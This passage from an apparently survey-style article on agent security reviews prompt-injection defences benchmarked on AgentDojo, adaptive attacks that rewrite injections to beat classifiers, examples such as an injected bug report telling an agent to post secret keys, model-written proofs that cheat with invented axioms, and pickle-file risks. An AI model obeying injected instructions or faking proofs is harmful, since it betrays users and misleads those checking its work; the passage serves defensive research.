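A successful proof gives false confidence if the contract is wrong. In another of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The obvious contract requires only that both files be gone at the end. The plan `delete_file("*.txt")` satisfies this contract, but it also deletes every other text file in the folder.

Meijer's remedy is a "frame condition", which requires everything else to stay as it was. But the article adds it only to the contract of the `delete_file` tool, where it protects files that don't match the pattern. Every text file matches `*.txt`, so the plan would still pass. The contract for the user's request also needs a frame condition that protects every file except the two the user named.

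Models can make this problem worse. GitHub Next calls it "vibe verification" when a model writes its own specification and picks statements that are easy to prove but rule out almost nothing. To avoid this, PDD Kit asks the team questions in plain language, and two reviewers must approve the answers. It then turns what it can into a Verus contract and covers the rest with tests.

Researchers have begun to score the two steps separately. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) reports how many programs pass the prover, but its main measure also requires the proved contract to match the original request. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), models write the specification before the code, and the benchmark compares the specification with a list of obligations it should contain.

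Careful human review can miss errors in specifications. Ye and colleagues checked all their specifications by hand, then let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs revealed several errors that the reviewers had missed. This method can't detect a specification that is possible to satisfy but describes the wrong behavior.

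But a contract can rule out a class of attack without describing everything the program should do. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) presents a preview of cuda-oxide, which uses Lean to prove that a GPU kernel never reads or writes outside its arrays and has no data races. A kernel that subtracts two arrays when it should add them still passes, but it can't corrupt memory. Because the proof happens at compile time, the kernel needs no bounds checks while it runs. Pasham warns that the preview's guarantees probably have flaws.

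### Code outside the proof

A proof may also be about something slightly different from the program that runs. Crichton notes that developers can verify a system's design in one language and still make a mistake when they write the real program in another. AutoSpec narrows that gap by translating the Rust code automatically, but its translation treats decimal numbers as exact. In the proof, 0.1 plus 0.2 equals 0.3, but ordinary 64-bit computer arithmetic gives 0.30000000000000004. A proof of this kind therefore wouldn't cover the rounding errors in a model server, where a language model performs billions of such inexact calculations.

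Lean lets a programmer attach different executable code to a function, so that the proof is about one version and the computer runs another. Ye and colleagues screen for this and for invented axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. They rejected as cheating 14% of GPT-5.5's attempts on the specifications it failed to complete. A company that accepts proofs from an untrusted model needs the same checks, which become part of its trusted base along with the prover and compiler.

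The contract for `send_payment` depends on outside code too. Verus can prove that the program passes account number 4417 to the function, but not that the bank's server credits that account. The Lean proof for LLMbda also does not cover the code that contacts the model provider.

### Judgements that nobody can specify

Language models are most useful for tasks that are hard to define exactly. Nobody has a formula for what makes an email summary faithful or for how much of an invoice a customer really owes. In Meijer's verified plan, the step that summarises the mail still calls a language model, and the proof does not limit what the summary contains. Meijer recommends conventional guardrails for that step.

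A proof can handle such a call by allowing for every answer the model might give, as the `if` in the payment program does. But as with the address-book rule, an attacker can still inflate the bill up to the limit without making the program violate its contract.

If the company kept a purchase order for the printing job, the contract could require the payment to equal the amount on the order. The model's reading of the invoice would then no longer determine how much the program paid, though someone would still have to decide that the order was right.

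## Attacks blocked and tasks lost on a shared benchmark

Labels, types and policies all stop some attacks and interfere with some legitimate work. Researchers have tested several of the agents described so far on the AgentDojo benchmark, which measures both effects.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings for an agent: an office with email, a calendar and files, the chat program Slack, a travel agency, and a bank. Each setting has a suite of user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are things an attacker might want. The first version had these sizes:

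| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The benchmark pairs every user task in a suite with every injection task. In the banking suite, one user task is to pay the bill in `bill-december-2023.txt`, much like the invoice example, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. For each pair, the benchmark places the attacker's text in data the agent will read during the user's task, such as a file or an email. In the standard wording, the attacker tells the agent that it must do the attacker's task before the user's.

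After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated bank or mailbox to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes in runs without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met. Utility under attack counts the pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.

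Papers report different totals because the benchmark has grown. It has over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Some of the new pairs come from *AgentDojo Inspect*, a US government version that added attempts to steal workspace data in bulk.

### The results side by side

Several of these papers use a system named CaMeL as a baseline. Garby and colleagues describe it as adding code to the dual-model pattern. A privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter labels the program's data and checks the labels before each tool call. With its policies switched off, CaMeL still separates the two models but doesn't check where data came from.

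| System | Suites | Model | Runs of each case | Utility, policies off | Utility, policies on | Successful attacks, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | Banking | GPT-5.2 | 3 | Not reported | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL | Banking | GPT-5.2 | 3 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| ELBA | Slack | Four models | 1 | 67% to 86% | 38% to 48% | 0 of 1,260 |
| CaMeL | Slack | The same four | 1 | 62% to 81% | 19% to 29% | 0 of 1,260 |
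| TACIT | All four | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Not reported | 40% to 64% | 0 of 963 |
| TACIT | All four | o4-mini-high | 1 | Not reported | 48% to 69% | 1 of 963 |
| FIDES | All four | GPT-4o | 5 | 50% to 65% | 41% to 59% | 0 after review |

Garby and colleagues produced the results in both banking rows. Zhou and colleagues produced those in both Slack rows, using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The designers of TACIT and FIDES tested their own systems. The Slack ranges run from the lowest to the highest result across models, and the TACIT and FIDES ranges run from the lowest to the highest across suites.

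The table can't be used to rank the systems, because they were tested with different models, suites and attack wordings. With policies enabled, only 231 of CaMeL's 432 banking runs under attack finished. TACIT's utility figures also seem to come from runs under attack, because its banking score with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56.94%, matches 82 of 144 pairs of user task and attack. No whole number of the 16 user tasks gives that percentage.

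AgentDojo's automatic checks make mistakes too. In the travel suite, one injection plants a recommendation for a rival hotel in the reviews of the hotel the user wants. TACIT booked the right hotel but quoted its reviews in full, and the check recorded a successful attack because the rival's name appeared. This was TACIT's only failure in 1,926 trials. Odersky and colleagues point out that TACIT's policy allows an agent to show its user public reviews.

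Utility scores can be too high. FIDES's designers tested a version that could never look at untrusted text. By their classification, it should have been unable to complete any of AgentDojo's travel tasks, yet it scored 43% on them, because some checks were incomplete and the planner sometimes guessed correctly or was right to do nothing.

### Architecture and enforcement

Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 banking pairs by what the agent's plan could do. In 97 of them, the attack requires a tool call that the plan never contains. For example, the user asks for a summary of recent transactions and the attacker wants a payment. Because the agent plans before it reads any data, this attack fails even without label checks.

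In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contains a call that the attacker could exploit. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the attacker only has to change the account number.

About two thirds of the pairs therefore test the two-model design, not the labels. Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of the LLMbda agent's 1,296 attacked runs. Both successes were among the 423 runs on the harder pairs, while the other 873 runs used the 97 easier pairs. Repeating a pair three times adds less evidence than testing three different pairs. Garby and colleagues calculate that even a perfect score on the 47 harder pairs is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

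Few attacks succeeded against CaMeL even with its policies switched off, so enforcing them could block only a few more. The table includes only attacked runs that finished.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, easier pairs | Attacks that succeeded, harder pairs | User tasks completed, policies off | User tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 99 | 0 of 141 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
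| MiMo-v2.5 | 1 of 241 | 3 of 141 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

With policies on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished. But at most four attacks per model succeeded without the policies, and the policies caused 14 to 16 of the 48 task runs to fail.

The two attacks that succeeded on easier pairs did so when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Although this plan was fixed in advance, it allowed almost any action because the file's instructions could determine which tool ran.

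The LLMbda agent completed 36 of 48 tasks with its label checks on, while CaMeL completed 32 without policies. This is weak evidence that label checks don't reduce the number of tasks completed, because both figures come from three attempts at the same 16 tasks and have wide margins of error. With policies on, CaMeL completed 18. That gap is larger, but the two agents enforce different rules. The LLMbda agent uses only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner may endorse untrusted data. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

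Agents that use TACIT or ELBA can read untrusted text and then write another program, so Garby and colleagues argue that every pair is effectively a harder one for these agents. Odersky and colleagues don't report how the same models did on AgentDojo without TACIT, so we can't tell from TACIT's near-perfect score how many attacks the types stopped.

### Where the lost tasks go

FIDES completed fewer tasks than an ordinary agent mainly because the model had to work with hidden variables, which it often handled badly. Blocked calls caused a smaller part of the loss. On the banking tasks, an ordinary GPT-4o agent with no policies completed 98.8%, FIDES without policies completed 65.0%, and FIDES with policies completed 52.5%. On the Slack tasks, the figures were 93.3%, 63.8% and 47.6%.

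That part of the loss should shrink as models improve. When the stronger o1 replaced GPT-4o in FIDES, utility on the travel suite rose from 41% to 68%. Hiding data selectively still worked better than applying the same policies to an ordinary agent, which then completed only 37.5% of banking tasks and 20.0% of Slack tasks. FIDES reduced the number of genuine successful attacks from 152 to zero. Without its policies, 21 succeeded.

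On Slack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with policies on, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed 4 to 6. ELBA also led in the attacked runs, completing 40 to 52 of 105 against CaMeL's 22 to 30, which makes it less likely that the gap of a few tasks on such a small suite was luck. ELBA's agents can respond to what they read, whereas CaMeL writes one program in advance. The extra calls to the model make ELBA about three times as slow.

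Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's utility as comparable to CaMeL's published figures. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With that model, the two systems scored within nine percentage points of each other on three suites, and TACIT was far ahead on travel (64.3% against 1.4%). With o4-mini-high, CaMeL did much better on two suites, completing 81.4% of workspace tasks against TACIT's 52.9%, and 68.6% of Slack tasks against TACIT's 47.6%.

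### Models that already resist the stock attacks

Losing tasks to a defence is hard to justify if the model already resists injections. In 2024, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against the best agents just under a quarter of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, no stock attack succeeded against ELBA or CaMeL with any of the four models, even when their policies were off. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the stock attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

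But the stock attack is a fixed piece of text, and a real attacker can rewrite it. Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that a weak defence can easily beat any one attack, and they meant AgentDojo to be a framework to which researchers would add new ones. AutoDojo automates this. A language model looks at which injections have worked so far, guesses what kind of defence it faces, and writes a new version. It learns only whether each attempt succeeded, and it gets six rounds. These are results for agents that use GPT-4o-mini:

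| Defence | How it works | Stock attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier looks for injected text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier looks for injected text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A model removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on the agent's actions, plus a model that judges instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's perfect score therefore depended on the wording of the stock attack. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, though it also reduced utility the most on four of five models. CaMeL and ROPE, another system that tracks where data came from, don't have to recognise an injection, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker as long as the systems' policies are correct.

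GPT-4o-mini is an old and easily fooled model, and adapted attacks did less damage with other models. PIGuard let through 4.6% of these attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DRIFT let through 1.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Better evidence about strong models comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to write prompt injections. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It could also break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 resisted every stock attack in the Slack tests, but that isn't enough to show that it is secure.

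OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell for only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is the best evidence for relying on the model, but the model had been trained to resist that attacker, and OpenAI reports finding new attacks as it trained stronger attackers. A 0.05% rate still means one success in 2,000 attempts, and sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing.

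AgentDojo's usual attacks also arrive by only one route, the data that tools return. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put the same attack text either there or in a tool's description. When the text moved to the description, the attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash but fell from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs among 13 models, the safer model depended on the route. The median increase over the usual test was 1.4 percentage points, so the usual test didn't miss a large weakness in most models. But the result matters for agents that plan before reading any data, because their planners still read tool descriptions.

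Zhou and colleagues avoided the question of how good an attacker's wording is by assuming that it always works. In ELBA, a sub-agent normally receives a task along with any untrusted data. They changed the code so that a sub-agent whose data contained an injection received only that data as its prompt. The attacker's instructions became the sub-agent's whole task. Each model attempted the 105 Slack pairs seven times, for a total of 735 runs:

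| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The perfect scores depend on a manual correction. AgentDojo flagged 29 of the 2,940 runs because an agent had opened a fixed web address, but Zhou and colleagues found no security violation in any of them.

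This test gives the clearest measure of what enforcement adds. Policies cut the share of attacks that succeeded from as much as 42%, depending on the model, to zero. They also reduced the number of tasks each model completed by between 172 and 245, out of 735. The test doesn't measure how often a real attacker could take over a sub-agent, so it can't show whether the protection is worth the lost tasks for a particular agent. The case for policies is strong for an agent that can move money or read private messages, because a single successful attack may do great harm. An agent also doesn't have to abandon every blocked task. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the policies to decide which calls need a user's approval, as Prudentia does.

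### When the user defers to a document

The policies work less well when the user's request leaves the important decisions to someone else's text. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks into three groups:

- In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, such as a new address to put on an account.
- In a "param-open" task, the user names the action but leaves details to a document. Paying the bill in `bill-december-2023.txt` is one of these.
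- In an "action-open" task, the user lets the document choose the action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the stock attack succeeded on 87.5% of action-open cases and on 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the other two groups. Filters didn't remove the difference; with PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded on 54.2% of action-open cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones. An attacker who can add an item to a to-do list doesn't need to write anything that looks like an attack, because every item on the list is an instruction.

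Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in every group. Progent and DRIFT achieved this partly by allowing only tools that read data for many action-open tasks. This blocks the attacker's payment, but it would also block a genuine payment on the same list.

The LLMbda agent's two failures were of this kind. Both were payments made on instructions in a forged file. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case, and CaMeL's designers consider it outside the threats their system addresses. FIDES blocks payments made on instructions in a file, including genuine ones.

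Garby and colleagues combine two different problems when they suggest that four independent systems have run into the same limit. The LLMbda agent and CaMeL both made payments on the instructions of a forged document. CaMeL, TACIT and FIDES all had trouble with the hotel reviews, mainly because of a fault in the scoring. The forged document is the real limit, because the user has asked the agent to obey text that the attacker controls.

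AgentDojo may understate how often this problem arises. *AgentDyn* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for having simple tasks and no helpful third-party instructions. An agent can score well on such a benchmark by ignoring all third-party instructions. *AgentDyn* adds 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, some of which include third-party instructions that the agent needs. Ma and colleagues expect real requests to be vague more often than precise, because people use agents to avoid spelling out details.

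## How model sharing moved from pickle to safetensors

Most of the agent defences tested on AgentDojo are research systems, and agents complete fewer tasks when using them. Safetensors has much smaller drawbacks. It stores the same arrays as a PyTorch file and usually loads faster, and Hugging Face has offered it for free since September 2022, so it is a favourable test of whether developers adopt safer tools. Its adoption is also unusually easy to measure, because Hugging Face keeps each public model in a repository, a folder with a dated record of every change.

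### Converting older models

Hugging Face built an automatic converter to help owners of existing models switch to safetensors. The converter loads a repository's PyTorch file, writes a safetensors copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the owner can merge, close or ignore. Anyone can request a conversion for any public repository, so an owner may receive a pull request that a stranger requested.

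In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) examined older repositories. In August 2024 they listed nearly a million repositories and selected the 1,032 that predated safetensors, had changed during 2024 and contained a saved model. They then went through 4,889 recorded changes to model files and identified each file's format from its contents.

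Only 418 of those changes added safetensors files, and 95.7% of the 418 came from merging the converter's pull requests. Of the repositories that used the converter, 394 (98.7%) kept their old PyTorch files. These figures imply that about 400 of the 1,032 repositories (39%) had accepted a conversion.

That 39% probably overstates how often owners of older models accepted a conversion pull request. Merging one counts as a change, so a long-neglected repository entered the sample if its owner accepted a conversion in 2024, but not if the owner ignored it. PyTorch's own format remained the most common in the sample every year through 2024.

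The first repositories to adopt safetensors were those of two well-known language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One developer added safetensors files to both six days after the format was released. The developer had contributed to safetensors and belonged to the organisations that owned the repositories.

Casey and colleagues also found a burst of 131 conversions on March 27, 2024. They suspect that Hugging Face had just released a more secure converter. A month earlier, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer had shown how to hijack the old one, which had to load other people's pickles to convert them.

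### Why most requests stayed open

Across the whole site, the converter had opened more than 43,000 pull requests in about 35,000 repositories. Of these, 83.5% were still open and 13.9% had been merged. The merge rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Among requests made by Hugging Face's own staff, 93% were merged.

Casey and colleagues suggest that most developers either don't trust the converter or don't want to use it. An open request shows only that nobody acted on it, though, and many could be open because the owners no longer maintain their models. Staff may also have had more influence over the repositories they chose to convert.

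Only 27 of the pull requests had at least two comments from people, so there is little direct evidence of owners' reasons. The owners' main worry was whether the converted file would work. Some reported missing files, worse results, or corrupted files that crashed on loading. One user had refined a model, but the converted file behaved like the unrefined version. In another discussion, developers confirmed that the converter checked some aspects of how the model ran but did not compare its hidden states, the intermediate values inside the network.

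One developer questioned the point of safetensors, and Hugging Face's developers replied by warning about what an attacker could do with a pickle file. In a similar exchange, another developer answered that safetensors files loaded much faster in the program they used, and considered this more important than the protection against attacks.

Casey and colleagues also analysed 418 discussions from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Many developers wanted to know how to load the new files or fix an error. Some mentioned the danger of pickle, and others compared loading speeds. One proposed turning off safe saving because their model didn't support it. The researchers selected discussions that closely matched a search phrase and did not count how many developers held each view, so the results don't show which reason was most common.

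Casey and colleagues take the complaints about changed behaviour as a sign that saving a model as safetensors may alter it. But they did not reproduce the failures, and a faulty conversion could cause the same symptoms without any flaw in the format.

### Popular models in March 2025

Kellas and colleagues, who built PickleBall, measured the formats of popular models at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025, counting a repository as popular if it had at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last measurement, 44.9% of 16,661 popular repositories contained a pickle. About 21% offered their models only as pickles, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. More than 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

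Monthly downloads of repositories with pickles rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), but this may not mean that people used pickle more. Of the 2.1 billion, 1.7 billion were downloads of repositories that also contained safetensors files, and the totals don't show which file people loaded. Repositories that offered only pickle had just over 400 million downloads. Much of the increase may also reflect the growth of Hugging Face, since the number of repositories that met the popularity threshold grew sevenfold during the study, from 2,296 to 16,661.

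These statistics also don't reflect most of the converter's effect. When an owner accepts a conversion and keeps the old file, the repository still contains a pickle, so the 44.9% doesn't change. The conversion helps only people whose software loads the new file. Casey and colleagues warn that the two copies can also end up different if the owner later updates only one.

Some repositories contain a pickle even though their main model doesn't need one. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released the large language models Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as safetensors files. Kellas and colleagues found that people who adapted these models sometimes published an extra pickle containing their training settings. That pickle could run code when loaded.

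### Newer models

Qin and colleagues, who built the DITTO scanner, found pickles in a much smaller share of newer repositories. Of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, 929 (9.3%) contained one. The two studies counted different repositories, so the difference between 44.9% and 9.3% does not measure how much pickle's share fell.

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
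|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| Created | Any time up to March 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Monthly downloads | At least 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| How they identified pickles | File extensions | File extensions, then scan results or further tests |
| Repositories with pickles | 44.9% | 9.3% |

The first study included every popular repository on the site. Many predated safetensors, and their owners had little reason to remove files that still worked. The second study included only new repositories, whose owners could choose safetensors from the start.

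Both figures could be true on the same day. If all 16,661 repositories in the first study stayed popular and kept their files, about 7,480 of them would contain pickles. Adding the 10,023 newer repositories, 929 of which contain pickles, gives about 8,410 out of 26,684, or 31.5%. Pickle's overall share would have fallen by 13 percentage points even though no one had deleted a pickle and more repositories contained one.

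The difference in methods probably explains little of the gap. A file extension such as `.bin` doesn't prove that a file is a pickle, so Qin and colleagues tested the suspected files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. They ruled out only 580 of 10,125 suspected files.

The 9.3% shows that most people who publish a popular model no longer include a pickle. It doesn't show how many of them chose safetensors, because some use other formats, such as llama.cpp's GGUF. It also doesn't show how quickly habits changed, which would require the same count for repositories created in earlier years. Some important new models still include pickles. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM all published them during the period, and the most popular pickle had 7.2 million downloads a month.

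Repeated measurements with the same method could show the trend more clearly. Guo (2026), a doctoral student at Victoria University of Wellington, presented such a study in October. It tracks 41 formats through snapshots of 10,000 models at 39 points in time, covering 56,533 models in total. The talk's abstract gives no results.

### Code that still loads pickles

PyTorch's weights-only loader rejects some harmless pickles. It would at least partly block 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories in Kellas and colleagues' sample, and those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a single month.

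Some libraries avoid the resulting errors by turning the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, disables the weights-only loader inside its own loading function because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. Users who install a newer version of PyTorch for its safer default therefore lose that protection when they load a model through flair. One flair model, which finds names in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times. Kellas and colleagues checked it by hand and found it harmless, but they consider such a check too much work for every user to repeat.

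Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for similar problems in developers' programs. They searched GitHub for code that mentioned any of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scanner had flagged, and found 3,757 of the models in 5,040 projects. They then examined non-test Python files from 817 projects and identified 533 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could let a pickle run code.

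In 272 of those places, the program used a loading function that had no safeguard. In the other 261, a safeguard existed but the developer had left it out or disabled it. None of the recurring code patterns the researchers found checked where a model came from or whether someone had altered it.

The 533 cases aren't all equally dangerous. Scanners raise false alarms, so a flagged model may not be malicious. Nguyen and colleagues also count a call to PyTorch's loader as unsafe if the developer didn't explicitly turn on the weights-only setting. PyTorch has turned it on by default since version 2.6, so some of these programs would be protected on a computer with an up-to-date version of PyTorch, without code changes.

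The researchers also examined the 24 models that other people had made from one flagged model, a sentiment classifier. Only four had moved to safetensors, while the others kept the old format. Developers who start from a pickle may simply keep that format.

Switching to safetensors doesn't remove every risk. In 48 places, programs used a setting that lets Hugging Face's Transformers library run code from a model's repository. That code is separate from the model file, so it can run even if the weights are in safetensors.

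### Formats that store more than numbers

Many developers want one file that restores a complete model, including the structure of its network. Pickle can do this and safetensors can't, which is one reason developers still use pickle. The popular library scikit-learn, which is for simpler kinds of machine learning, has traditionally saved complete models with pickle or related tools.

Other formats try to offer the same convenience more safely. Keras, another AI library, describes a model's structure in JSON, but the description can include Python code for custom parts of the network. Its "safe mode" is supposed to stop that code from running. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in tools that promised security while letting users share complete models. Each allowed a malicious model to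 run code, and some affected Keras's safe mode.

The researchers also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that security-related names and claims made them more likely to trust a setting. A developer who moves from pickle to Keras's format may wrongly believe they have the same protection as someone who moves to safetensors.

### What persuaded developers to switch

Older models moved to safetensors mostly through automation. Almost all the safetensors files that Casey and colleagues found came from the converter, which created the file and left the owner only to decide whether to accept it. Most owners never decided, so automation alone was not enough to move the older models.

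For new models, which need no conversion, the default format probably matters more. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its site. The history of the older repositories fits this explanation. Few owners added safetensors files without the converter before November 2023, and most who did so added them later. If common libraries had started saving safetensors files by default, owners would have begun adding them during ordinary updates. But growing familiarity with the format could have produced the same pattern, and none of these studies separated the two causes.

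Faster loading gave developers a reason to switch to safetensors even if they weren't worried about attacks. They notice the speed every time they use a model, but may never notice an attack that safetensors prevented. The comments that Casey and colleagues collected show that speed mattered to some developers, but not how many would have switched without it.

Hugging Face created safetensors out of concern about security, and some developers share that concern. There is less evidence that it drove most individual decisions to switch. Model owners who feared pickle files would have had a reason to delete them after converting, though keeping them avoided breaking other people's programs.

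Users don't seem to choose models mainly by format either. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) compared popular and unpopular models in a sample of 66,909. Safetensors was more common among the most downloaded tenth than among the bottom 80%, but the association was only 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. The association with likes was 0.069, which the researchers class as negligible. Even the small link with downloads may not reflect users' preferences, because popular models may also have attracted more conversion requests.

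On April 8, 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. According to Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation now holds the project's trademark and code repository, and the two main developers still lead the project. Existing files and programs work as before. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) quotes two Hugging Face developers who call the move a step towards using a safe format "everywhere by default". This change could reach developers who have never thought about file formats.

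PyTorch still saves models with pickle unless the developer chooses otherwise. Hugging Face is working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself may save models with safetensors. If that became the default, a developer could publish a safer file without installing a converter, merging a pull request or knowing about pickle. Programs that save whole Python objects would still need another format.

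## Whether developers adopt safer languages and agent tools

An automatic converter, a default setting and faster loading all helped safetensors spread. Tools for securing agents are newer, and there is less evidence about who uses them. A research prototype shows that a tool works, but perhaps only its designers run it. When a company offers the tool in a product, customers may never turn it on. A tool that is on by default reaches people who have never heard of it, but only usage data can show how many people keep it on.

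| Kind of tool | How far it has got | Usage figures |
|---|---|---|
| Typed agent programs, such as TACIT and ELBA | Research prototypes | None from their designers |
| Label tracking, such as FIDES | Experimental option in Microsoft and GitHub products | None in Microsoft's announcements |
| Cedar rules for tool calls | Full AWS product, for customers who set it up | None in AWS's announcements |
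| Limits on which websites an agent may use | Built into Chrome's agent in a simple form | None in Google's announcement |
| Lists of forbidden commands | Option in several coding agents | Counts of public projects |
| Sandboxes for shell commands | On by default in Codex, Cursor and Zed | A third of requests in Cursor |

### Labels as an option

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) presented FIDES, the label-tracking system, as Microsoft research in May 2025. A year later, Microsoft added it to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the feature as experimental, and developers have to turn it on.

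Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker adds a line to a public report telling the agent to read `.env`, a file that often contains secret keys, and post its contents as a comment. The agent can read the file, but FIDES labels the contents private, and the comment tool accepts only public data. FIDES therefore blocks the comment or asks the user to approve it.

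This works only if the developer has labeled what the file-reading tool returns. FIDES currently treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgot that label would let the agent post the keys. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block more of the agents' calls until somebody had labeled every tool.

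GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, can also track labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains that users must first switch on an experimental flag. Even then, the agent enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own server.

Microsoft has published a gateway that lets developers connect other companies' tools. For each tool, somebody has to define the format of the results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft hopes more companies will add labels to their own tools, so that every customer doesn't have to repeat this work.

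### Rules and website limits in products

AWS has gone further with Cedar. On March 3, it announced the full release of its rule-checking service in thirteen of its regions (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

Customers attach their rules to a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway checks each call and hides from the model any tool that the rules would always block. However, customers have to set this up, and the rules don't apply to calls that bypass the gateway.

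Google limits which websites Chrome's agent can read and act on for its user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design with two lists for each task, one of sites that the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. If the agent is buying a T-shirt, for example, Chrome doesn't show the model an advertisement from an unrelated site, because that site is on neither list.

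Chrome enforces the lists with ordinary code, but a model helps select the sites on them. Google doesn't give that model the text of web pages, so an attacker's page can't directly manipulate it into adding a site. The wrong site could still get onto a list if the model misjudges what the task needs.

Parker says the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act and lacked this design's separate list of sites it could read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers in early 2026 and found that a successful prompt injection could still enable data theft across sites in several, including Chrome with Gemini.

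### Which coding agents use a sandbox by default

Sandboxes have spread furthest in coding agents, though companies have chosen different defaults. OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox unless the user turns it off. By default, commands can write only to the current project and can't use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI requires the sandbox when its own staff use Codex.

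The code editor Cursor also confines its agent's commands by default, according to Cursor's *Terminal*. Zed, a rival editor, turned on a sandbox for all users in version 1.14. On Windows, both sandboxes depend on the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which some users don't have.

Claude Code has a sandbox too, but it is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Even after a user turns it on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing, unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

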